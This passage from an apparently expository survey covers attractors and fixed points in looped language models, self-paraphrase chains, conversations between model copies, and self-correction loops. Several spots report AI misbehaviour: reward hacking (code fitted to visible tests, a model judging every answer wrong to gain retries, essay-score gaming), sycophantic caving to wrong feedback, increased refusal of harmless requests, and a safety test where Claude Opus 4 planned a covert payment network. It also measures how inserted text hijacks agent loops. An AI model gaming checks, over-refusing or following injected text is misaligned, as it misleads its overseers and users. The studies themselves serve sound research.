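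The exact training signal at a fixed point includes the factor (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian of G with respect to y. It accounts for how a small change in the weights keeps feeding back through the loop. If G is the map ay + c, the fixed point is c/(1 − a), and a small increase in c moves it by 1/(1 − a) times as much. With a = 0.5, the factor is 2. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad mostly replace the factor with 1, which in this example keeps the training signal's direction but halves its size. In a test with a 60-million-parameter model, the exact calculation lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91, but needed 4.8 times the memory and took 2.7 times as long per training step.

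These are the perplexities on held-out text:

| Size | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

The Attractor Models had 3 to 4 percent lower perplexity than Parcae and used 25 to 31 percent less computation in training. On two of the four reported measures, the 770-million-parameter model outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text. The larger transformer was slightly better on the other two, including perplexity on held-out text, although the abstract says that the smaller model outperforms it.

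It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from solving for a fixed point. At 770 million parameters, the listed settings give the Attractor Model 37 distinct layers, while the transformer and Parcae each have 18 at the same width. After training, one solver step gave the best results at every size, and the backbone's proposal alone was about as good. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization, because the training signal pulls the proposal toward the fixed point the solver would find. Training a transformer with the same backbone but without the attractor module would show whether training with the module helps or the deeper backbone explains most of the gain.

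The researchers also tested small networks on puzzles, with about 1,000 training examples for each type. With 27 million parameters, their model solved 91.4 percent of the hard Sudokus and 93.1 percent of the hard mazes. With 7 million, it solved 54.3 and 46.7 percent, while an existing recursive network called TRM solved 74.7 and 85.3 percent. When they enlarged TRM to 27 million parameters, it solved none. These networks fill in the whole grid at once, so the results are weak evidence about text generation.

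### When the solver does not converge

A transformer block can have a fixed point that the solver fails to reach. In the 60-million-parameter tests, the share of tokens that converged within the step limit depended heavily on how the model used the proposal:

| Use of the proposal y₀ | Tokens that converged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state only | 12.4% | 51.92 |
| Joined to the state as a separate input at every step | 88.6% | 36.81 |
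| Added to the state at every step | 99.7% | 34.05 |
| Solver starts from zero instead | 71.3% | 43.87 |
| Solver starts from random noise instead | 78.9% | 41.26 |

When the proposal was used only as the starting state, the module received no further information about the prompt. If it had converged to one fixed point from every starting state, that point would have been the same for all prompts and useless for prediction, so training would have penalized such convergence.

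Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training itself keeps the attractor module stable. As an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, the factor (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ grows without limit, and they expect this to stop training from crossing into the unstable region. In one dimension, where J is a single number a, the factor is 1/(1 − a), which does grow without limit near a = 1. But a loop also loses stability at a = −1, where it begins to alternate between two values, and the factor is only 1/2 there. Replacing the factor with 1 removes the barrier entirely. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees contraction in a trained transformer block, although they generally observed it in their experiments.

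### Memory in a loop that settles

If a loop reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, its final state depends only on the weights and the prompt. Input injection keeps supplying the prompt but not the results of earlier passes, so an intermediate result has to stay in the state until the model uses it.

One way to keep it is to let some entries of the state, called channels, decay slowly. If a channel keeps half of its value on each pass, 0.4 percent remains after eight passes, while a channel that keeps 99 percent still has 92 percent. Buehlmaier measured the price of slow channels in a small, randomly initialized variant of Parcae with 32 channels:

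| Fraction kept per pass | Spectral radius of the whole update | Passes needed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all channels | 0.901 | 168 |
| 0.5 in 31 channels, 0.99 in one | 0.991 | 1,535 |
| 0.99 in all channels | 0.997 | 5,014 |

A single slow channel made the loop take nine times as long to settle. Each channel kept a fraction of its state below 1 on every pass, as in Parcae, so the states stayed bounded. Even so, one or two in ten of the random networks were still changing after 20,000 passes. When each channel kept 90 percent of its state, 29 percent of the networks with 256 channels were still changing.

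A loop can also retain information without slow decay. For example, a loop with three positions can map (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (c, h₁, h₂), where c comes from the prompt. Each pass moves every value one position to the right, so after three passes the state is (c, c, c). The spectral radius is zero, so no trace of the starting state remains, yet the loop carries c through three passes.

Buehlmaier trained small models on a memory task in which the model had to reproduce a symbol after a gap of up to six positions. Attention reached back only one position, so the symbol could move only one position per pass, and the model had eight passes. It learned the task equally well whether each channel directly kept 50 percent, 2 percent or none of its old value on each pass. The block relayed the symbol, so memory in this task did not require slow channels. A model that learned to keep a fraction of about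 0.5 still came to rely on this direct retention. When Buehlmaier set the fraction to zero after training, accuracy on the longest gap fell from 100 to 14 percent.

The trained model with the learned fraction lost its answer when run for more passes than it was trained on, whereas the relay in the three-position example would keep its answer forever. On the longest gap, the model's accuracy was 100 percent at the trained eight passes, 89 percent at nine, 42 percent at ten, and no better than guessing from twelve on. Yet training had made the fixed point more stable, reducing the spectral radius there from 0.84 to 0.72. The answer appeared briefly as the model moved toward a state from which its output layer could not read the answer, though a separately trained readout might.

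Buehlmaier then varied the number of passes between 7 and 16 during training. Accuracy was high across that range but fell outside it, so the models worked over a wider range of passes, but still a limited one. Models that kept 50 percent of each channel could learn the task under these conditions, while those that kept 2 percent or nothing stayed at chance. The reason is unclear, but retaining some of the state may simply make training easier, as residual connections do in ordinary transformers. These are single-author experiments on models thousands of times smaller than Parcae, and most of the settings with varying passes had only one or two runs.

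### Accurate loops that do not contract

In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) found that strongly contracting networks can be less accurate. They trained looped attention networks on Sudoku with 16 passes and measured the largest Lyapunov exponent over those passes. The accurate networks had exponents near zero, and the best had slightly positive ones, about 0.1. At that rate, a small difference grows about fivefold in 16 passes. Networks designed to lower an energy function at every step, which forces them to settle, had negative exponents and were less accurate. They report similar exponents for image classification and a language-modelling task.

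An exponent near zero is plausibly better than a strongly negative or positive one. At −0.5 per pass, a difference between two states shrinks to 0.03 percent of its size in 16 passes, so the network soon loses distinctions it might still need. A large positive exponent would let irrelevant differences grow until they dominate. Consistent with this, a training penalty that kept the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1 improved accuracy, while a penalty that pushed the network toward the energy-lowering design reduced it. The second penalty also restricts which functions the network can represent, so faster convergence may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

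These networks kept improving when they ran for more than 16 passes, even though small differences between their states could grow. Fixed points, which Blayney and colleagues suggest make extra passes reliable, therefore can't be a general requirement. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Tomihari and Karakida left out feed-forward networks and the masking that prevents attention from using later tokens, and the four looped language models have both.

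### Settled on a wrong answer

A looped model can converge to a wrong answer. For example, the map h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 1 settles at 10 even if the right answer is 12, and further passes only bring it closer to 10. In Geiping and colleagues' first failed run, the states reliably converged to one that gave the same prediction at every position.

Convergence is a poor guide to accuracy in the looped model Huginn. Without a system prompt, fewer than 1 percent of GSM8K problems contained a question token whose state failed to settle. But the model solved fewer than half of the problems, even with 32 passes. Instability is therefore unlikely to explain most of its mistakes, although the count excludes the tokens of the model's own answers.

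The stopping rule in Attractor Models checks whether another step would change the state, not whether the prediction is right, so the solver also stops when the state has settled on a wrong answer. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts a model on reasoning tasks. To find out, a study would have to run a model for many more passes than in training, measure both accuracy and how much the state changes on the same problems, and check whether wrong answers become right before the state stops changing.

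## Passing a model's text back to it as new input

In a text loop, a program outside the network sets the model's next input, so the loop's behavior depends on both the program and the model. Agents that revise their own plans and chatbots that talk to each other work this way.

### Three update rules

Let x(t) be the text that the model reads in round t, and y(t) the text that it generates. The program can build the next input in three ways:

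- **Replace:** x(t+1) is y(t). The model sees only the latest text and a fixed instruction, such as a request to paraphrase it.
- **Append:** x(t+1) is x(t) followed by y(t). Many programs cut the result to a maximum length, dropping the oldest part.
- **Dialogue:** the program keeps the history but labels it as turns. Each of two models reads its own texts as its earlier replies and the other's texts as messages from a user.

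The effect of changing one text depends on whether each new text replaces the last as input or is added to the earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose texts have some measurable feature, such as average sentence length. When the average of this feature across the texts a model reads shifts, the model's next text shifts by half as much. Now suppose the feature is raised by 1 in the tenth text. If each text replaces the last, text 11 shifts by 0.5, text 12 by 0.25 and text 30 by about a millionth. If the texts accumulate, the altered text is only one of the ten the model reads, so text 11 shifts by just 0.05, but the effect fades more slowly and text 30 still shifts by 0.03.

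### Paraphrase cycles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the replace rule by having eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each round starting from the previous paraphrase. Each paraphrase came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. Paraphrasing a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority, then a "protection" against a majority "overpowering" it, then a "safeguard" again.

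To measure this, the researchers used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled to between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds before. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are average similarities, and the paper does not report what share of the texts entered an exact cycle. A high score also doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would score 1. Comparing every round with every other gave better evidence, because the even rounds resembled one another and so did the odd ones.

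One would expect a request for different wording to produce a cycle of two. Suppose A is the most probable way to express a meaning and B the second most probable. A model that reads A has to write something else, so it writes B, and when it reads B it writes A. When the researchers also showed the model the previous paraphrase, so that the new one had to differ from two texts, a cycle of three appeared. Other tasks that a later round can undo gave similar results. Translating paragraphs into Chinese and back scored 0.87, and switching between formal and informal style scored 0.65.

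The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the program picked one of four similar instructions at random each round, and when it alternated between four models, which suggests that the models favor similar wordings. Other changes weakened them:

| Change to the paraphrasing of paragraphs | Score without the change | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure | 0.80 | 0.67 |
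| Synonyms in 5 percent of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5 percent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5 percent | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A score of 0.67 still indicates a strong cycle. It means that texts separated by two rounds were 0.33 apart on average, while a direct paraphrase was 0.68 away from its source.

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made the texts differ more but did not remove the alternation, and temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. However, the standard procedure generated ten candidates per round and passed on the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds. Passing on a random candidate instead weakened the cycles.

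### Greedy and sampled chains

With greedy decoding, exact arithmetic and a maximum text length, a loop that replaces its text at each step must eventually repeat. There are only finitely many possible texts, say N, so among any N + 1 consecutive texts, at least two must be identical. Since the same text always leads to the same next text, everything after the second copy repeats what followed the first.

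This argument holds for any model, but it is almost no help in predicting when the repetition starts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. If the model mapped each text to one chosen at random, the first repeat would take about 10⁴⁷ rounds. Real chains repeat after a few rounds, so the model must map many different texts to the same few paraphrases.

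In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues took the first sentences of 450 documents and had each of four models rephrase them 50 times. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins".

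Sampling makes the process a Markov chain, in which the current text determines only the probability of each possible next text. If the program samples without restriction, every text has some chance of following every other, so the chain can escape any cycle. With top-p sampling, however, the chain can get stuck in a small set of texts, just as a single output can get stuck in a repetition loop.

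In practice, most sampled chains neither got trapped nor explored freely. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p sampling at 0.9:

| Result | Film scripts | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences in the first 50 rounds (mean) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Different sentences in all 500 rounds (mean) | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at most three different sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
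| Chains that still produced a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

By the end, at least two thirds of the rounds had repeated an earlier sentence, but most chains were still producing new ones. The researchers estimated that a typical chain would produce one of about ten core sentences 62 to 74 percent of the time. Even after 500 rounds, the chains had not settled into stable long-run frequencies.

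These results are compatible with the paraphrase cycles that Wang and colleagues found at similar temperatures. Geng and colleagues counted two sentences as the same only if every character matched, so a chain could produce a new sentence each time and still alternate between two groups of similar ones. They also took one sample per round instead of choosing the most probable of ten.

Exact repeats are rarer in longer texts. When the model rephrased whole paragraphs, the same paragraph seldom came back within 50 rounds, but individual sentences often did. This is because a paragraph has far more possible wordings than a sentence. If each of five sentences has ten usual wordings, the paragraph has 100,000 combinations.

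### Moving a settled loop

Inserting text into a loop that has settled into a pattern may move it to a different one. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much text this takes, mainly in 30-step loops with GPT-4o-mini. The last 4,000 characters of the running text were converted into a vector and assigned to one of 12 clusters of similar texts. Kaplanski inserted text partway through a run and checked whether the run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

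When the loop appended each output, inserting about 40 tokens (two sentences) of text that fitted the conversation was enough to make half of the pairs end in different clusters. Larger insertions raised this share to 67 percent, while off-topic text had little effect. Even without an insertion, 35 percent of pairs ended in different clusters because of random sampling, so the insertion accounts for at most 32 of the 67 percentage points.

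Many of the moves did not last. Kaplanski measured persistence in two ways, and compared a loop that kept only the last 12,000 characters with one that kept everything:

| Result at the end of the run | Last 12,000 characters kept | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| The run had moved and was still outside its original cluster | 36% with 400 tokens | About 50% with 400 tokens, 75–80% with 1,500 |
| The run had moved and was still in the cluster it first moved to | About 16% with up to 400 tokens | 51% with 1,500 tokens, 32% with 2,000, 41% with 3,000 |

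With the limit in place, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, leaving only the model's reactions to it. The limit also makes it harder to correct a loop that has gone wrong, because a correction drops out just as an attack does.

The limit has a smaller effect than the extremes in the table suggest. With 400-token insertions, the largest tested in the limited loop, removing the limit raised the share of runs outside their original cluster from 36 to about 50 percent. The rest of the increase came with larger insertions, which were tested only without the limit. Neither persistence measure subtracts the moves that undisturbed runs make.

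The drop from 51 to 32 percent in the last row is probably a measurement artifact. Just after a large insertion, the 4,000 characters consist mostly of the inserted text, so the program assigns the run to a cluster that the model's own writing may never match. After another 50 steps, the three rates were 53, 46 and 46 percent.

Loops that replaced their text appeared much more fragile because the inserted text became the next input and erased everything before it. Nearly every insertion changed the final cluster. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step but kept the model's own output as the next input, only 12 to 32 percent of runs switched. In one kind of dialogue loop, five off-topic tokens gave a switching rate of 62 percent, which again includes pairs that would have diverged anyway.

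These are one author's experiments on a small, older model, with a repeat on another OpenAI model. They measure how similar texts are, not whether they are correct. They do show that a claim about how easily a loop can be hijacked means little without the loop's update rule, its memory limit and the rate at which undisturbed runs diverge.

### Conversations between copies of a model

The best-known result from a text loop comes from letting two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk without a task. Anthropic described these conversations in May 2025 in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. According to a passage quoted in Nautilus, 90 to 100 percent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. They then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit,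 emoji or empty messages, according to the card as quoted in IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*. One conversation in a set of 200 contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The figure of 90 percent or more applies only to the turn to consciousness as a topic, although some later accounts use it for the whole progression.

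Conversations between copies of newer Claude models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, summarizes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The bliss state ended 32 percent of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 but none in the tested models from Haiku 4.5 onward. Instead, 57 percent of Opus 4.6 conversations and 66 percent of Sonnet 4.6 conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 percent ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not finish the conversation.

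Other developers' models can also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stages in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

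Sonnet 4.5 is not among the seven models in the notes, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. The categories also differ. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted "symbolic compression" as part of the bliss state, while Anthropic counted collapse into emoji separately. The share of conversations that reach bliss therefore depends partly on how researchers define bliss.

Conversations with an assigned topic also settle into recognizable patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented each message as a vector and subtracted the average vector for its topic, so the remaining differences mostly reflected style. Debates between copies of the same model started out alike but ended in a region of the vector space typical of that model.

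In debates between different models, the two final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than the models' usual endpoints. To measure how far each model moved toward its partner, Ko and Geiping used a scale on which 0 is the model's own usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The models moved far in other directions too, so their endpoints were not just mixtures of two styles.

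### Competing explanations for the bliss state

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to an image model repeatedly copying a picture, which can turn a slight bias into a caricature. If each reply is a little warmer or more philosophical than the message before it, many turns can produce an extreme. This fits the differences between models and between generations of Claude, since each would amplify its own biases. But, as with the supposed selection for agentic characters, the effect of a repeated bias can also level off. When Ko and Geiping had models discuss topics without assigning them sides, the models' stated opinions settled at levels typical of each model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

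Ko and Geiping summarize another account, in which training defines the model's assistant character mainly by how it responds to people. With no person in the conversation, little constrains that character, and the model may fall back on whatever its training reinforced most.

The topic may also matter more than the presence of a second model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tested models one at a time, prompting each to keep attending to its own processing. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families then claimed to have experiences and described them in similar terms. This suggests that talk about consciousness does not require two models, though it doesn't explain why conversations shrink to emoji. Such claims are not good evidence that the models have experiences.

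These accounts could all be partly right. Researchers could distinguish them by starting the same models on an unrelated subject, or by replacing one side of the conversation with prewritten human messages, to see which end states still occur.

### When settling is a failure

A paraphrase cycle is a problem for someone who wants many different training examples, because it does not provide variety, but it does not necessarily damage the meaning. In the study by Wang and colleagues, similarity to the original text fell in the first round and then changed little for most models.

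But their similarity measure can miss changes that a reader would notice. One paragraph originally called Australia the best country in the world, but by the seventh round GPT-4o-mini had weakened this to one of the most remarkable places on Earth. The original also claimed that goods from all over the world "are made right here on our shores", and the first paraphrase changed this to products being available there. Meanwhile, the text was already alternating between "promoting fair compensation" and "advocating for fair pay". A loop can settle on stable wording after losing a claim, and further rounds cannot recover the claim unless the program also supplies the original.

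An open-ended conversation is harder to call a failure because it has no task to abandon. An exchange of single emoji has lost nearly all its content, but a circular discussion can remain coherent. The clearest failures occurred in Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, yet about 13 percent of interactions still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one test, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, the model began by planning a covert network with encrypted payments and ended with a few words on emptiness and a gateless gate. It had clearly lost its subject, though this also ended the harmful planning.

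Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether such conversations make a model less safe. They placed finished conversations before hazardous requests, and the share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve. The rise was larger after conversations that had reached bliss, but most of those conversations came from different models than the others. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may have contributed little. Grok 4.3 also became about six times as likely to refuse harmless requests.

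The program's stopping rule may also cause some of these end states. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations, the copies did so after about seven turns on average. The 30-turn conversations continued long past that point, and the circular discussions between copies of Mythos Preview were about being unable to stop.

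## Revising answers and acting with feedback from outside the model

Some text loops have a task with a right answer, unlike paraphrase chains and open-ended conversations. In these loops, the program can add a critique to each round so that the model can fix problems in its last answer. Whether this improves the answer depends largely on where the critique comes from.

### Draft, critique and revision

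*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of this loop. One model writes a draft, criticizes it, and rewrites it using the critique. The program repeats the last two steps up to four times and keeps all earlier drafts and critiques in the context. In one example, a model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one by one, criticized it as slow, and replaced it with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

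The loop helped most on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts, the share it covered rose from 15 to 45 percent. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The critique was the weak point, since ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94 percent of the mathematics answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

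A critique by the same model adds computation but no new facts. A test result, a proof checker's verdict or a tool's output can tell the model something it did not know. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision without such outside help. They asked models to review their answers and try again, and accuracy on GSM8K fell, in percent:

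| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

All but the first row come from samples of 200 problems, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss amounts to three problems.

Earlier studies had reported gains because their programs used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that rule, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3 percent on GSM8K and went from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. But the rule would help even if the model revised its answers by guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two rounds of guessing among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to about 88 percent.

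Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a poor first prompt. When they reran a task like the one with given concepts, revision raised the score from 53 to 61 percent. With clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 82 percent and revision lowered the score to 75.

### The two-rate model

Let c be the share of wrong answers that a round corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils. If A(t) is the accuracy after t rounds, then

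A(t+1) = (1 − s) A(t) + c (1 − A(t)).

This is the earlier recovery model with whole answers in place of tokens. Accuracy tends to c/(c + s), and each round leaves a fraction 1 − c − s of the remaining distance. If a round corrects 20 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones, the limit is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent:

| Starting accuracy | After one round | After two | After three | Limit |
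|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 80% |

The same revision procedure can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. At 90 percent accuracy there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so a round of revision helps only if c is more than nine times s.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this formula on eight language models and eight datasets. They estimated c and s from a single round, and their predictions of accuracy over five rounds closely matched the results. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still approached the same value. If a perfect outside checker prevents the model from spoiling right answers, s is zero and the formula gives a limit of 100 percent.

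That last prediction holds only if every wrong answer can be corrected. Suppose each round corrects 40 percent of the remaining wrong answers to half of the questions the model first got wrong, and none of those to the other half. Then c falls from 20 percent in the first round to 15 percent in the second, because a smaller share of the remaining errors can be corrected. Even a perfect checker could not bring such a model to 100 percent. Yang and colleagues also gave the model only its latest answer in each round, whereas Self-Refine keeps the whole history, which could change both rates over successive rounds.

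Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured one round of revision in 29 open-weight models. The tests were GSM8K, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and judgments about what correlations imply (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang's counts give these rates, in percent:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after | Limit c/(c + s) |
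|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2 | 26.5 | 3.4 | 71.5 | 89 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 92.2 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 86.1 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 88.2 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 43.0 | 65 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus had similar rates on both tests, but revision helped on the test where it started at 64 percent and slightly hurt on the test where it started at 92 percent. On GSM8K, a token limit cut off about half of its reasoning, so the figures do not measure what it could do with a higher limit.

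The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B is less impressive than it looks because Zhang's set-up probably produced unusually poor first answers. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 84.4 percent for the same model on the same test without revision. Zhang could check only two of the 82 combinations against the original paired records.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. A program can also try to predict from the first answer whether the model should revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0 percent. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B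 on Corr2Cause, accuracy stayed at 56.1 percent with selective revision and rose to 83.7 percent when every answer was revised.

### Training models to check their work

Reinforcement learning can improve both rates. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that training Gemini 1.5 Flash raised c, the share of wrong answers it corrected, from 9.5 to 14.5 percent and cut the figure for spoiled answers from 15.8 to 1.4 percent. The reported accuracies fit only if the figures for spoiled answers are shares of all problems. On that reading, s fell from about 30 to 2 percent, and the limit c/(c + s) rose from about 24 to 86 percent.

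Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, trained models to judge their own answer and revise it only if they judged it wrong. During training, the program rewarded both correct answers and correct judgments. At test time the models had no outside help. These are the results on the 500 problems of MATH500, in percent:

| Model | Right answers recognized | Wrong answers recognized | Accuracy before and after revision |
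|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9 | 4.4 | 53.2 → 52.4 |
| The same, trained | 91.2 | 65.8 | 62.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.8 | 14.3 | 76.0 → 76.1 |
| The same, trained | 94.2 | 76.4 | 80.3 → 82.3 |

The untrained models recognized wrong answers so rarely that some of their verdicts may have been unreadable. If so, part of the improvement is better formatting. Most of the gain in accuracy came from better first answers.

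Recognizing an error is easier than repairing it. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly flagged its answer as wrong on about 25 percent of all problems and mistakenly flagged a right answer on another 5.5 percent, but revision raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. If revision spoiled none of the flagged right answers, it repaired 12 percent of the flagged errors. If it spoiled all of them, it repaired 34 percent.

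The training can go wrong in two ways. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer, its second answers increasingly repeated its first ones. When rewards for later answers also counted toward earlier judgments, the model learned to judge every answer wrong, because this gave it another attempt.

Ma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the correction rate and lowered the spoiling rate in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model checked its first answers by solving the problem again, it recognized 91 percent of the right ones and 57 percent of the wrong ones. When it checked them without re-solving, it recognized 83 percent of the right ones and 68 percent of the wrong ones. Re-solving is therefore better when most answers are already right, because it rejects fewer right answers.

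### Later rounds

Most of the improvement comes in the first round. When Jiang and colleagues gave the small model up to eight attempts, accuracy kept rising, but much more slowly after the second. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three corrections with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. When the program accepted a new answer only if it improved a separate score, the second and third corrections added nothing and sometimes made results slightly worse. If the rates stayed at 20 and 5 percent, the second round's gain would be three-quarters of the first's. A sharper drop suggests that the model cannot fix most of the errors left after the first round.

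The spoiling rate can also rise. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flagged a growing share of wrong answers over repeated rounds but also left fewer right answers alone. This change was not visible in their overall accuracy as judges, which was mostly 60 to 80 percent.

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give a final answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what they write after first reaching a candidate answer. Over 90 percent of these reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. But the models may have fixed many errors before reaching that answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 of the final answer per reasoning text, and found that corrected steps were more likely to be right than the originals.

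Planting an error tests recovery more directly. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, changed steps in models' reasoning and had the models continue from there. Many open-weight models recovered, including some not trained in long reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to judge its own solutions improved its recovery from a corrupted start. Both results are evidence, at least for mathematics, against LeCun's premise that a text that has gone wrong never recovers.

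### When the outside check is wrong

Suppose a program asks for new solutions until one passes a set of tests. Each attempt is right with probability p, every right solution passes, and a wrong one passes with probability f. If attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted solution is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) f).

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 81 percent, far better than a single attempt. With p = 0.03, it is only 24 percent, because on a task this hard the loop usually finds a wrong solution that passes before it finds a right one. Reducing f to 0.01 raises this to 76 percent. More rounds do not help, since the loop stops at the first solution that passes. A model that can read the tests may do worse than the formula predicts, because it can write code that works only on those tests.

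Tests can also reject correct work. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases while they revised code over several turns. Even the latest models in the study often followed the bad feedback instead of keeping a correct program. Adding such cases to the training data reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

A user's doubts can have the same effect. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) included questions that have no answer. When GPT handled one of these correctly and the user then questioned its reply, its next reply was wrong 10 to 14 percent of the time.

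### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The term usually refers to training, but reward hacking can also occur in a text loop with fixed weights, where researchers call it in-context reward hacking. Pan, He and colleagues studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), using 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. After five rounds, human graders scored all the versions using the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded more than one version from the same series of rewrites.

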